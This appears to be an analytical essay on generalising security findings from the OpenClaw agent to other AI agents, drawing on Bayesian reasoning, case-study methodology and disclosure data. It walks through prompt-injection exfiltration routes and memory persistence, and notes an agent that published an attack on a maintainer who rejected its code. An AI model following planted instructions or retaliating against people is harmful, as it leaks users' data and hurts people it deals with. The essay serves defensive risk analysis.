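# How far conclusions from one deployed AI system generalise to a class of agent systems

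## What one case can show about a class

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, as well as through text. Many companies and open-source projects now offer agents, and few analysts have the time or access to examine them all. Researchers, regulators and corporate security teams therefore often study a single well-documented product and apply what they learn to similar ones. The product they study is the case, the systems they extend their conclusions to are the class, and any member of the class that nobody has examined is a target.

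John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to support a general conclusion, while in other matters a great many agreeing instances are not. A chemist who carefully measures the properties of a new substance can state them for every sample of it, but one reliable report of a grey crow would outweigh any number of sightings of black ones. Among software agents, two copies of the same release are about as alike as two samples of a pure substance, but two products that share only the label "personal agent" may differ in nearly everything that affects risk.

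### The parts of an agent

Every agent has an underlying model, the language model that produces its decisions. Given the text so far, the model outputs either a reply or a request to use a tool. The scaffold is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, keeps state between steps and turns its outputs into actions. The deployment features are a particular agent's permissions, tools, memory, safeguards, human approval and users. Two people who install the same scaffold with the same model can face very different risks if only one of them connects it to a bank account.

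OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025, under another name. A user installs it on a computer or a rented server and gives it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It has no language model of its own. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a software layer that lets one installation call models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others, and switch between them according to performance, cost or availability. "OpenClaw" therefore names only the scaffold, the software around the model, and a finding about OpenClaw that doesn't specify the model describes an incomplete system.

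*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into five components: a gateway, a runtime, a tool layer, a skill mechanism and persistent sessions. A message from Telegram first reaches the gateway, which checks the sender and picks the session it belongs to. The runtime adds stored context and calls the model. If the model outputs a tool call, the tool layer runs the command or opens the web page and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a reply. Skills are folders of written instructions for a particular job, sometimes with scripts, and anyone can publish one.

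According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an OpenClaw agent can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, with access to a messaging channel, send messages to anyone. On the default settings for a single trusted user, it runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval, which the developers describe as a deliberate choice. Access to the agent is more tightly controlled. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, the gateway on an ordinary machine accepts connections only from that machine, and most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't process the message. The defaults therefore restrict who may talk to the agent far more than what it may do afterwards. Web pages and forwarded documents need no pairing code, which leaves room for prompt injection, where an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads,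 against its user's wishes.

The agent's memory consists of plain text files. OpenClaw's memory documentation describes one file for the user's preferences and another, MEMORY.md, for lasting facts and decisions. Both load at the start of a session. Dated daily notes hold working detail, and the agent searches the older ones when it needs them. According to an older OpenClaw security guide, full session transcripts and the credentials for connected accounts are also kept on disk. The guide warns that any program or person with access to the file system can read the transcripts.

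Several companies sell or host products that run on this code. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes five.

| Product | Maker | Where it runs | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | User's computer | Installs like an ordinary desktop application |
| QClaw | Tencent | User's computer | Remote control through WeChat |
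| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Cloud, or linked to a local OpenClaw | Runs on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | Cloud | One-click set-up with prebuilt toolkits |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | Cloud | Works inside the office suite Feishu |

In *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a look back at OpenClaw's first year, the Spanish technology site Xataka adds Xiaomi's MiMo Claw and LG's ThinQ Claw. It separates these from imitators such as Google's Gemini Spark, whose makers set out to build their own agents.

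OpenClaw itself also changes. According to the announcement of version 2.0, which OpenClaw published in August 2026, the release included more than 16,000 pull requests (bundles of code changes) that touched memory, skills, models, security and much else. The statement "OpenClaw does this" may therefore be true of one version and false of another. A usable case is one release, with one model and one set of settings, on a given date.

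### Illustrative cases and verified evidence

An illustrative case shows how a risk could arise, even if no one has checked the public description of the system. Verified evidence is a finding that someone independent of the maker has observed, tested or reproduced. Readers easily confuse the two because both are usually presented as short accounts of a named product.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) distinguish reported security concerns from confirmed vulnerabilities. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and 358 issues labelled as security-related in its public code repository. Reading by hand left 162 posts and 180 issues, about half of those labelled, that described a concrete security concern. From one post they drew a diagram of a possible leak: a user asks the agent to debug a project, and the agent searches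 the configuration files, opens one that contains passwords or access keys, and repeats them in its answer. They used dummy secrets and called the diagram an "illustrative reconstruction". They also attached 521 labels from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses to the reports, and they explain that a label records evidence of a type of weakness, not confirmation that an attack would work. Citing the study for "521 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw" would therefore misrepresent reported concerns as confirmed findings.

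A flaw in OpenClaw is at the other extreme, because outsiders found it, tested the fix and tied both to release numbers. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Depthfirst disclosed on February 1, 2026 that an attacker could run code on a victim's machine after a single click. OpenClaw had already patched the flaw in version 2026.1.29, but Depthfirst and another firm, Snyk, then found the fix incomplete, and version 2026.1.30 followed. This outside work made the finding firmer but also narrower, because it covers installations older than the fix and supports no conclusion about copies updated in time. Makers' documentation, news reports and user complaints fall between these extremes, and their weight depends on who checked what.

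### Five kinds of claim

An analyst with good evidence about one case may want to use it to claim that a risk is possible in the class, explain how the risk arises, estimate how common it is, rank systems against each other, or attribute the risk to every member. One case can strongly support some of these conclusions but provides no support for others.

A single case is most useful for showing that something is possible. The one-click flaw refutes the claim that no personal agent could let a stranger take over its user's machine, however many other products are secure. But the event must have happened, in a system that belongs to the class, and in the way the claim describes. Willison (2026) recorded an incident that may meet only some of these conditions. An account on the code-sharing site GitHub submitted clearly AI-generated code to matplotlib, a plotting library for Python. Scott Shambaugh,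 a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission, and the account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him. Willison thought the agent was running on OpenClaw, partly because the account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji. If he was wrong about that, the incident still shows that some agent can publish an attack on a named person. But if a human operator told the agent to write the post, the incident does not support the claim that agents retaliate unprompted.

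An analyst may learn more about how a risk arises from one case than from a survey of fifty. In a single system, the analyst can follow an attack through each component, change one setting and run the attack again. Jin and colleagues argue that text an attacker plants in one conversation can reach later ones through stored sessions. A tester can check this on a single OpenClaw installation in an afternoon. A positive result establishes one route to harm in that system. Other agents may fail by other routes, and even in OpenClaw this one may account for few of the incidents that users suffer.

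Estimating how common a risk is requires a denominator, which a single case does not provide. Xataka cites an audit by the firm Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in OpenClaw's skill store, about 12 per cent. Wang, Ba and colleagues cite a Cisco finding that 26 per cent of roughly 31,000 public agent skills contained at least one vulnerability. These figures are compatible, since a vulnerable skill need not be malicious, but both are rates of skills and neither gives the share of agents at risk. Xataka's count of 42,000 OpenClaw installations exposed on the internet has no denominator. Counts also depend on how failure is defined. OpenClaw's developers usually close a report of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past an authentication, policy or sandbox control, so a tally of accepted vulnerabilities would leave out many incidents that a user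 would call a failure.

A comparison needs at least two systems under the same test. Wang, Gao and colleagues ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and the five derivatives in the table, and found that their weak points differed. Testing only OpenClaw would not have shown whether its results were good or bad for an agent of its kind.

One case can show that a risk is possible in a class, but it can't establish that every member shares the risk. It can only refute that claim. For example, KimiClaw disproves the claim that every product based on OpenClaw passes a request for a sensitive system file on to the agent. Its web interface blocks messages that contain forbidden terms, including the path of the file that lists a Linux machine's user accounts, before they reach OpenClaw. As with Mill's chemist, the exception is when we also know that the members are identical in the respect that matters. If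 one unmodified copy of a release contains faulty code, every unmodified copy of that release contains it. For two different products, somebody has to show that they are identical in that respect.

### What a single case does to an estimate

One case is weak evidence about a rate. Let θ be the share of the class that is at risk, and suppose the analyst starts with a uniform prior, under which every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the mean is 0.5. The analyst draws one system at random, tests it and finds it at risk. The probability of that result is θ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by θ and, after normalising, gives a density of 2θ. Its mean is the integral of 2θ² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. The probability that the share lies below any value θ is θ², so the central 95 per cent interval runs from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 0.16 to 0.99.

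The best guess has moved from a half to two thirds, and the interval excludes very little. Much of the answer also comes from the prior. An analyst who first believed that about one system in ten is at risk (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9) would end with a mean of 2/11, or about 0.18. The standard exact confidence interval, which uses no prior, runs from 0.025 to 1.

All of this assumes that the system was drawn at random. If the analyst instead searched for a system that had failed, the search would succeed whether such systems made up 5 per cent of the class or 95, so finding one barely changes the estimate of their share. In a class of 20 systems, with every number of such systems from 0 to 20 equally likely beforehand, the discovery rules out only zero and raises the expected number from 10 to 10.5.

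Real cases mostly reach analysts by a mixture of the two. If a failing system is ten times as likely as a sound one to reach an analyst, the chance that the case is a failing one is 10θ/(1 + 9θ), and the mean of the estimate is 0.56 instead of 0.67. The bias is probably large for agents, because security firms publish when they find a security flaw, while a user whose agent sorted the mail without trouble has no reason to write about it.

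More cases help if the analyst draws them at random. If ten randomly drawn systems were all at risk, the estimated share of the class at risk would have a mean of 0.92 and an interval from about 0.72 to just under 1. The draws must also be independent. Wang, Gao and colleagues found substantial risk in all six products they tested, but the six share a codebase, so they are weaker evidence about agents in general than six unrelated products would be.

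### Choosing the case

If one case cannot establish a rate, there is much less reason to select it at random, and an analyst may do better to choose it deliberately. Political scientists have studied for decades how to make that choice. *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?* (Gerring, 2004) defines a case study as the intensive study of one unit to understand a larger class of similar units. Examining OpenClaw to learn about personal agents fits that definition.

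A typical case sits near the middle of its class, so it is the natural choice for describing what usually happens. But analysts can't call a case typical without knowing how the class varies, and for agents they generally don't know this. An extreme case lies far from the middle on some dimension, as OpenClaw on its default settings arguably does in its access to the host machine. In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg argues that extreme cases often reveal more than typical ones because more of the basic mechanisms are at work in them. This also makes them a poor guide to the average.

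In *Case Study and Theory in Political Science* (1975), Harry Eckstein proposed choosing a case by what a theory predicts for it. In a most-likely case, the theory should hold if it holds anywhere, so failure is strong evidence against it, while success adds little support. In a least-likely case, the theory is very likely to fail, so success is strong evidence for it. Flyvbjerg gives an example from occupational medicine. A Danish clinic wanted to know whether work with organic solvents caused brain damage. It chose a workplace that complied with all the safety rules, rather than a representative sample of workplaces. If the damage occurred even there, it would probably occur in workplaces that took less care.

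The same product can be either kind of case, depending on its settings. With its defaults, OpenClaw is close to a most-likely case for harm through prompt injection, because it runs commands without approval and its developers tell users to "assume the model can be manipulated". The older OpenClaw guide also contains a hardened configuration, which is close to a least-likely case because the gateway accepts only local connections, the agent is not allowed to execute commands, and the file and automation tools are off.

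A successful attack on a hardened configuration can be much stronger evidence that a problem is general than a successful attack on the default one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two theories are equally likely at first. Under the first, prompt injection threatens personal agents generally, and under the second, it threatens only loosely configured ones. If an attack on the default configuration would succeed with probability 0.95 under the first theory and 0.90 under the second, a success raises the probability of the first theory from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent. If the corresponding figures for the hardened configuration are 0.60 and 0.10, a success there raises it from 50 per cent to 86 per cent.

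This reasoning depends on knowing which cases are hard and which are easy, and critics focus on that assumption. In a later article on Eckstein's method, Gerring defended it only to a limited extent. The ordering is plausible in the solvent example because cleaner air means less exposure, but agents differ in several ways at once. An agent with fewer tools may run on a model that is easier to fool, and then a failure in the hardened OpenClaw would not show that the other agent fails too. An analyst who relies on a least-likely case should state what makes it least likely and check that the targets rank below it in that respect.

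### Generalising to a theory

Robert Yin, whose textbook *Case Study Research* first appeared in 1984, distinguishes two ways of generalising from a case. Statistical generalisation runs from a sample to its population, and depends on how the sample was drawn. Analytic generalisation runs from the case to a theory, which then makes predictions about other cases. Yin compares analytic generalisation with experiments. A physicist uses the result of an experiment to support or weaken a theory, which predicts where else the result should occur, and does not treat the experiment as a sample of one from the population of all experiments. The one-case calculation is therefore no objection to analytic generalisation, which does not involve estimating a share.

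A more troubling objection is that an analyst who looks at the case first can choose the theory afterwards, and any single failure fits many theories. If an OpenClaw agent leaks a password, the cause might be persistent memory, access to the command line, a weak model, a careless user, or a skill that a stranger wrote. Under each explanation, a different class of systems should share the problem. The leak alone does not show which explanation is right, so the analyst could choose the one that implicates the most products, or the one that implicates a competitor's.

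The usual reply is that a theory must correctly predict things about the case other than the event that suggested it. Donald Campbell argued this in *"Degrees of Freedom" and the Case Study* (1975), which partly retracted his earlier dismissal of single-case research. A useful theory has many implications for one case, and a researcher who checks them honestly will often have to reject it.

OpenClaw's memory can be used to test this. Suppose the theory is that planted instructions persist because the scaffold loads a memory file at the start of each session. Then an instruction in MEMORY.md should affect the next session without any search, while the same instruction in a daily note from last month should have no effect until the agent finds it by searching its notes. If MEMORY.md exceeds its size limit, the scaffold shortens the copy the model receives, so an instruction in the missing part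 should stop working even though it is still on disk. The rival theory, that the model simply follows planted instructions too readily, does not predict that moving the instruction to another file would matter before the agent reads it.

An analyst can answer most of the objection by writing these predictions down before the test. An explanation of the leak that comes only afterwards may be a good hypothesis, but it still needs its first test, ideally on a second agent that loads its memory in the same way and shares none of OpenClaw's code.

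## What a public product description can support

An analyst who cannot install a product, or has no time to test it, has to rely on published material. For a commercial agent, this is usually a marketing page, a demonstration video, some documentation and a few news stories. Each is good evidence for some claims, but often for less than the analyst wants to conclude.

### Kinds of public source

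In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed the literature on agents up to the end of August 2026. They sorted their sources into five categories and noted the strongest use and typical blind spot of each.

| Source category | Strongest use | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed benchmark or systems paper | Performance and failure on the published task, with the published model, scaffold and budget | Live permissions, changing interfaces, incidents over time |
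| Peer-reviewed physical experiment | Feasibility in a disclosed apparatus | Scale, rare hazards, other instruments |
| Preprint or technical report | Early account of a design, provisional results | Peer review, replication, selective reporting |
| Open technical specification | Defined roles, messages and security requirements | Quality of the implementations, reliability on real tasks |
| Maker's preview, system card or product record | Existence of the product, its stated design, the maker's own tests, admitted failures | Independent replication, complete denominators, fair comparison |

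The order of the rows is not a ranking. A specification is the best source on what a message between two programs must contain, but a poor one on whether agents finish their tasks. Zhu and Cai therefore grade the evidence for each claim separately rather than giving each system an overall grade. Nearly everything public about commercial agents belongs in the last row, which covers material of very different quality.

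A marketing page is reliable evidence of what the maker claimed, on what date and for which use, but it may not show that the capability exists. In May 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced proposed settlements with Cox Media Group and two other companies over "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly overheard people's conversations through their phones and other devices. According to Mondaq's *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks Of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims*, the FTC alleged that the companies were simply reselling lists of email addresses. According to The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleges in a September complaint against TSAI Pro that the AI trading bots the company offered investors for rent did not exist.

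A demonstration shows that the product completed a task at least once, if the recording is genuine. Viewers don't see the attempts that the maker discarded, and a polished presentation can affect their judgement of everything else. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reports that a panel at a global bank scored ten agent platforms on nine dimensions, and that the scores had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98. Alpha measures how closely scores on different items rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1. For nine items with equal variance, 0.98 implies an average correlation of about 0.84 between any two of them. The paper attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of a platform raises all its scores. A platform that really was better at everything would produce the same pattern, so alpha alone can't prove a halo effect,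 but in either case the bank learned little more from nine scores than it would have from one.

Documentation is more specific, and it is usually a good guide to settings, defaults and intended design because developers write it for people who will install the product and notice mistakes. It is most credible where it is unflattering, as when OpenClaw's developers state that their agent runs commands without asking for approval. But documentation can be out of date, and it describes what the software should do, which may differ from what a given installation does.

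In a system card, a developer can report which tests it ran on a model or product, what the results were and which failures it acknowledges. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that trust in such reports depends on the developer's honesty and completeness, because no vendor yet offers results that outsiders can verify cryptographically. Many cards also cover only the underlying model, and its answers in a chat window are weak evidence of how an agent built on it will behave when it can delete files.

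Readers can settle some questions from source code that they cannot settle from a product description. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of twelve open-source AI companions, assistants and supporting components, including OpenClaw, without running any of them. They could distinguish rules that the program enforces from rules that appear only in the model's instructions. The assistant Sentient's program holds back notifications during quiet hours, whatever the model outputs. In GAIA, another assistant, the model is instructed to end a mistakenly triggered background task without notifying the user, but no code enforces this. A product page could describe both safeguards in the same words. Reading the code does not show how often GAIA's model follows this instruction, or how people have configured their own copies.

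A press report can establish that something happened and who said so, and it is often the quickest way to find the original source. But press reports tend to leave out the conditions of a test. Tangermann, in *Blame Devin*, called the coding agent Devin "astonishingly bad at its job" and gave its success rate as 15 per cent. That figure comes from 20 tasks that one team chose for its own purposes.

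An independent test can verify claims in a public product description, but only for the release, tasks and settings tested. Testers may also have interests of their own, especially if they sell a competing product.

### The AI Agent Index

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic attempt to find out what agent makers disclose. They used language models with web search to find 95 candidate agents, checked these against other lists, and kept 30 that met their criteria on December 31, 2025.

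To qualify, a system had to show four properties:

- autonomy, so that it could do most of a task without continuous input from the user
- the ability to pursue a broad goal, which in practice meant at least three tool calls in a row without help
- write access to a computer and a choice of tools
- enough generality to handle vague instructions and new tasks.

It also had to meet at least one measure of importance: 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars on GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer belonging to one of several industry or transparency groups. Finally, the product had to be public, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills. The resulting list has 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms. It does not include OpenClaw, which was only weeks old at the time.

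Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Each handled certain fields across all the agents, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They used documentation, websites, demonstrations, published papers and governance documents, and sometimes opened an account to look at the interface, but they ran no experiments. The companies then had four weeks to correct their entries. Fewer than a quarter responded, and only four sent substantive comments.

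The annotators found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. About 56 per cent of the safety fields were empty (135 of 240), compared with about 8 per cent of the others (92 of 1,110). Makers are evidently much less willing to describe the safety of their products than other aspects of them.

| Category | Empty safety fields | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 69 of 104 | 66% |
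| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat applications | 42 of 96 | 44% |

For 25 of the 30 agents, the annotators found no internal safety results, and for 23 they found no information about third-party testing. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one. Four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card for the agent itself, although one of the paper's case studies gives the number as two. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, these four were also the only ones of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy to have a disclosed safety evaluation of the agent.

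Nearly all the agents rely on models from three families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. The exceptions are mainly Chinese products whose developers run their own models. An analyst can therefore often find a detailed safety report on a product's model but almost nothing on the product itself. Staufer and colleagues warn that these model reports may give regulators and buyers false assurance, because a product's risk also depends on its tools, memory and degree of autonomy. Outsiders can rarely learn more about the product by reading its code, because 23 of the 30 products are fully closed.

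These proportions apply to 30 prominent, general-purpose products at the end of 2025. The selection favours large companies, and smaller or specialised agents may disclose more or less. The annotators searched only in English and Mandarin.

### Undisclosed and absent

The annotators wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed an absence, so the main result does not show that more than half of safety measures are missing from AI agents. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private. For example, only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a published safety framework, but the researchers point out that the others may have frameworks that aren't documented publicly.

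Feng and colleagues faced the same problem even with source code. They distinguished several situations that a careless reader would all record as "the product doesn't do this".

| Situation | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is off by default | Flux, a mode of the companion Psycheros that writes notes about the passing of time, runs only after someone enables and starts it | The product has the capability, but an untouched installation does not use it |
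| The feature depends on another program | mcp-memory-service stores memories and has no means of contacting a user on its own | The program that uses it may still contact users |
| The evidence is missing | dylan-heartbeat saves diary entries, and the researchers found no code that feeds them back to the model | The question is open beyond the files they inspected |

A feature that is off by default can become a risk with one change of setting, so an analyst assessing risk should record the setting along with the feature. If a missing feature belongs to another program, the analyst has to examine the two programs together. If evidence is missing, the analyst needs to search further or ask the developer.

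Someone could object that this is too generous. A company with good safety results has every reason to publish them, so silence suggests that the results are bad or that there are none. The objection has some force, which increases with how often companies publish. Suppose that half of all makers run a certain safety test and 40 per cent of those publish the result (these numbers are invented). The chance that a maker that has published nothing ran the test is then 37.5 per cent, down from 50 per cent. If 95 per cent of those who ran it published, the chance would fall to less than 5 per cent.

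The first set of numbers seems closer to the current market. Companies have other reasons to stay silent, including legal caution and worry that details will help attackers. Even among the nine indexed agents with published capability scores, safety evaluations were often missing. An empty field should somewhat lower an analyst's confidence in a product and is a good reason to ask the maker, but an analyst can't conclude from it that no test took place.

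### Agent washing

Makers may also publish overly favourable claims. The consultancy Gartner (2025) uses the term "agent washing" for rebranding chatbots, assistants and conventional automation as agents when they lack substantial agentic capabilities. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine. This estimate calls for caution because it depends on how Gartner defines an agent, and there is no agreed definition. Gartner (2026) gave a similar warning about supply chain planning software.

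Debevoise's *Agent Washing* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, uses "agent washing" more broadly, to include real agents whose makers exaggerate their autonomy or reliability, or keep quiet about their risks. Debevoise observes that specific claims are easier to test. "Assists with analysis" is hard to refute, but anyone with access to the product can check whether an agent "reviews contracts".

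Devin, made by the company Cognition, is a well-documented example of a product whose claims outsiders tested. Cognition launched it in March 2024 as a fully autonomous software engineer. A video showed it completing a paid freelance job, and the company claimed that it resolved 13.86 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. Devin was certainly an agent, with its own browser, code editor and command line, but it was unclear how much it could do without help.

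Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) reported in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* that their team at the research lab Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks from their own work. Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive.

| Type of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
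| Modify an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin did well on the first two tasks, including one that moved data from the note-taking service Notion into a spreadsheet. A report on those two tasks alone would have resembled the demonstration video. Devin failed at later tasks that looked similar, and the testers could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. In one inconclusive case, they asked Devin to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service doesn't support. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that the service didn't have.

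The test is good evidence against the broad promise of an autonomous engineer, at least for this team's work, but it does not contradict the benchmark figure. Its success rate of 15 per cent (3 of 20 tasks) is close to Cognition's 13.86 per cent, though the tasks are too different for the match to mean much. The 15 per cent is also imprecise. Even if the 20 tasks had been a random sample of some larger set, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 38 per cent. They were not a random sample, and several of the failures involved programming tools that are central to Answer.AI's work but less common elsewhere. The testers also scored their own tasks, and they counted one piece of research as a success although some of its code was wrong.

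A second test gave a similar result. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at the company Liquid AI reported one full success and one partial success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (April 2025), the same engineer likened Devin to having three to five interns for each human engineer and was paying for a personal subscription, but still found that it failed when tasks became slightly more complex. Devin may have improved, or the engineer may have learned which tasks to give it, and two blog posts aren't enough to separate these explanations. Neither the posts nor the Answer.AI test shows how Devin performs today.

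Cognition's own account became narrower too. Its *Devin annual performance review 2025* called Devin "junior at execution" and recommended it for clearly specified tasks with verifiable outcomes that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. This claim is much easier to test than the one Cognition made at launch.

Exaggerated claims distort risk assessments as well as buying decisions. An analyst who assumed in 2024 that Devin could deploy whole applications unaided would have overestimated both its usefulness and what an attacker could do with it. But an incompetent agent can still be unsafe, as the day Devin spent on an impossible deployment suggests. If an agent has access to a company's servers, it can do damage by persisting with a bad plan.

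### Reasoning from an unverified description

An analyst can still use an unchecked description as a conditional premise. The analyst can write "if the product works as described, it acts without approval, and then the following risk arises" rather than "this agent acts without approval, so it is dangerous". The FTC reasoned this way about Active Listening. It alleged that the companies provided no such service, but added that collecting people's voice data without adequate consent would itself have broken the law if the service had worked as advertised.

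The premise needs a date and, where possible, a version. Feng and colleagues identify OpenClaw by the revision of the code they read, 9a5581b4ce23. A premise based on their work might be: "If OpenClaw at revision 9a5581b4ce23 works as its code indicates, an optional scheduled job copies recent material into lasting memory without notifying the user." Products that run on the maker's servers often change without a visible version number. In that case, the premise has to rely on the date when the analyst read the description.

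The next step is to ask of each conclusion whether it would survive if the description were wrong. Let D be the particular statement on which a conclusion C might depend. Then

P(C) = P(C | D) · P(D) + P(C | not D) · P(not D).

A conclusion C depends little on D when P(C | not D) is almost as high as P(C | D). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that C has a probability of 0.9 if D is true and 0.2 if D is false. If the analyst's confidence in D drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the probability of C falls from 0.83 to 0.55. If C instead has a probability of 0.85 when D is false, the same loss of confidence lowers the probability of C only from about 0.90 to 0.88. Analysts will seldom have precise numbers, but comparing the two conditional probabilities shows which parts of a description are worth checking.

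Perplexity Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, can serve as an example because its entry in the AI Agent Index is based on public information rather than experiments. If Comet worked at the end of 2025 as Staufer and colleagues describe, it carried out tasks without pausing for approval, and users could not easily intervene until it finished.

An attacker who hijacked Comet in the middle of a task could finish before the user was able to stop it, but only if Comet had no effective stop button. There is some reason to suspect that it had one, because Staufer and colleagues name four agents that lack a documented way to stop them, and Comet is not among them. An analyst should treat this conclusion as conditional until someone has tried to interrupt the agent.

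A second conclusion, that text on a malicious web page could make Comet act against its user's wishes, still holds. Security researchers reported such prompt injection vulnerabilities in 2025, and their findings don't depend on whether Comet paused for approval or could be interrupted. The conclusion should include the date of those reports, because Perplexity may since have fixed the flaws.

The third conclusion, that nobody outside Perplexity has tested Comet's safety, does not follow even if the description is accurate. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing, but they would also have found none if an audit had been kept confidential. The security researchers had also tested at least one aspect of Comet's safety. The analyst can say instead that a search of public sources up to December 31, 2025 found no third-party safety evaluation of Comet. That is true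 whatever Perplexity did in private, and it gives a prospective buyer good reason to ask the company for a test report.

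## Which systems belong to the class

Suppose an analyst has established that text on a malicious web page could make Perplexity Comet act against its user's wishes. To extend that finding, the analyst has to decide which other systems it covers. "AI browsers", "agents that read web pages" and "agents that can reach a user's accounts" each include different products. The analyst can define the class by product label, architecture, common origin, or the features that produce the risk.

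### Labels, architectures and shared code

Product labels are the easiest boundary to use because makers, journalists and buyers already sort products by them. The AI Agent Index does too, with categories for chat applications, browser agents and enterprise platforms. A label works well when the products under it happen to share the features that matter. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) recounts that in December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk reported more than 30 vulnerabilities across more than ten AI coding tools. Such tools can usually access source code, edit files and run commands, so it is not surprising that many of them fail in similar ways.

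"AI browsers" is a less useful label. It includes OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas even in logged-out mode, where, according to the company's security chief Dane Stuckey, the agent acts on web pages without the user's credentials. A hijacked agent in that mode can't open the user's bank account. The label also leaves out Google's Antigravity, a coding tool, so a warning about AI browsers would not have reached its users. Willison reported a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor in which a web page with instructions in one-pixel type made Antigravity collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by having a built-in browser agent visit a malicious site.

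An architectural class groups systems by their components and how those components connect. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a partly architectural definition to choose 22 systems. Each had to be public and interactive, work in several steps, and call tools or carry out actions. This definition suits a study of interfaces but is too broad for generalising about data theft. An agent that only runs a company's own tests on code written by its own staff would meet the technical criteria, even though no outsider can plant an instruction in anything it reads.

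The same definition is also too narrow. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists products from which attackers could extract private data, including ChatGPT in April 2023, when it was mainly a chat application. A chat window that displays images from any web address can be enough for a leak. The attacker's text makes the model write an image link with private information in the address, and the attacker's server receives that information when the window loads the image. Defining the class by architecture is right when the architecture causes the problem, for example if planted instructions persisted because the scaffold loads a memory file at the start of each session.

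Unmodified copies of a release share any fault in its code, so common origin is the most reliable way to decide which systems such a fault affects. It is less reliable for other risks, because those also depend on what each user connects to the agent. Google's Gemini Spark shares none of OpenClaw's code but could still present the same risk if it has similar access.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) argues that an agent's software components and the origin of its model are not enough to establish how secure it is. An inventory of components may show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. An agent's powers can also grow while its code and model stay the same, for example when an administrator adds a tool or gives the agent a login with wider access.

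Dutta and Moharir compared inventories of 13 open-source agents. An ordinary software inventory had the fields needed to identify 10.5 per cent of the applicable risk categories, against 100 per cent for their own format. The perfect score is not very informative, because they chose both the risk categories and the fields. The low score is more credible, because ordinary inventories have no fields for permissions or human approval.

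### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A feature-based class consists of the systems with the features a particular risk depends on. The best-known definition comes from Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". His "lethal trifecta" combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent with all three.

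Suppose an attacker emails the user a request to forward all password-reset messages to a certain address and then delete them. The user then asks the agent to summarise the inbox. The scaffold combines the user's request and the emails into a single input, and the model can't reliably tell which instructions came from its user. It may therefore output tool calls that search for the reset messages and forward them. Here, a single email tool provides the untrusted content, the private data and a way to send that data to the attacker.

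Users can also assemble the trifecta by accident. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting tools from different makers to an agent, and a user who combines a calendar tool with a web tool, each harmless alone, may complete the trifecta. GitHub's MCP software had all three features by itself. It could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could publish what it found by proposing a change to a public project.

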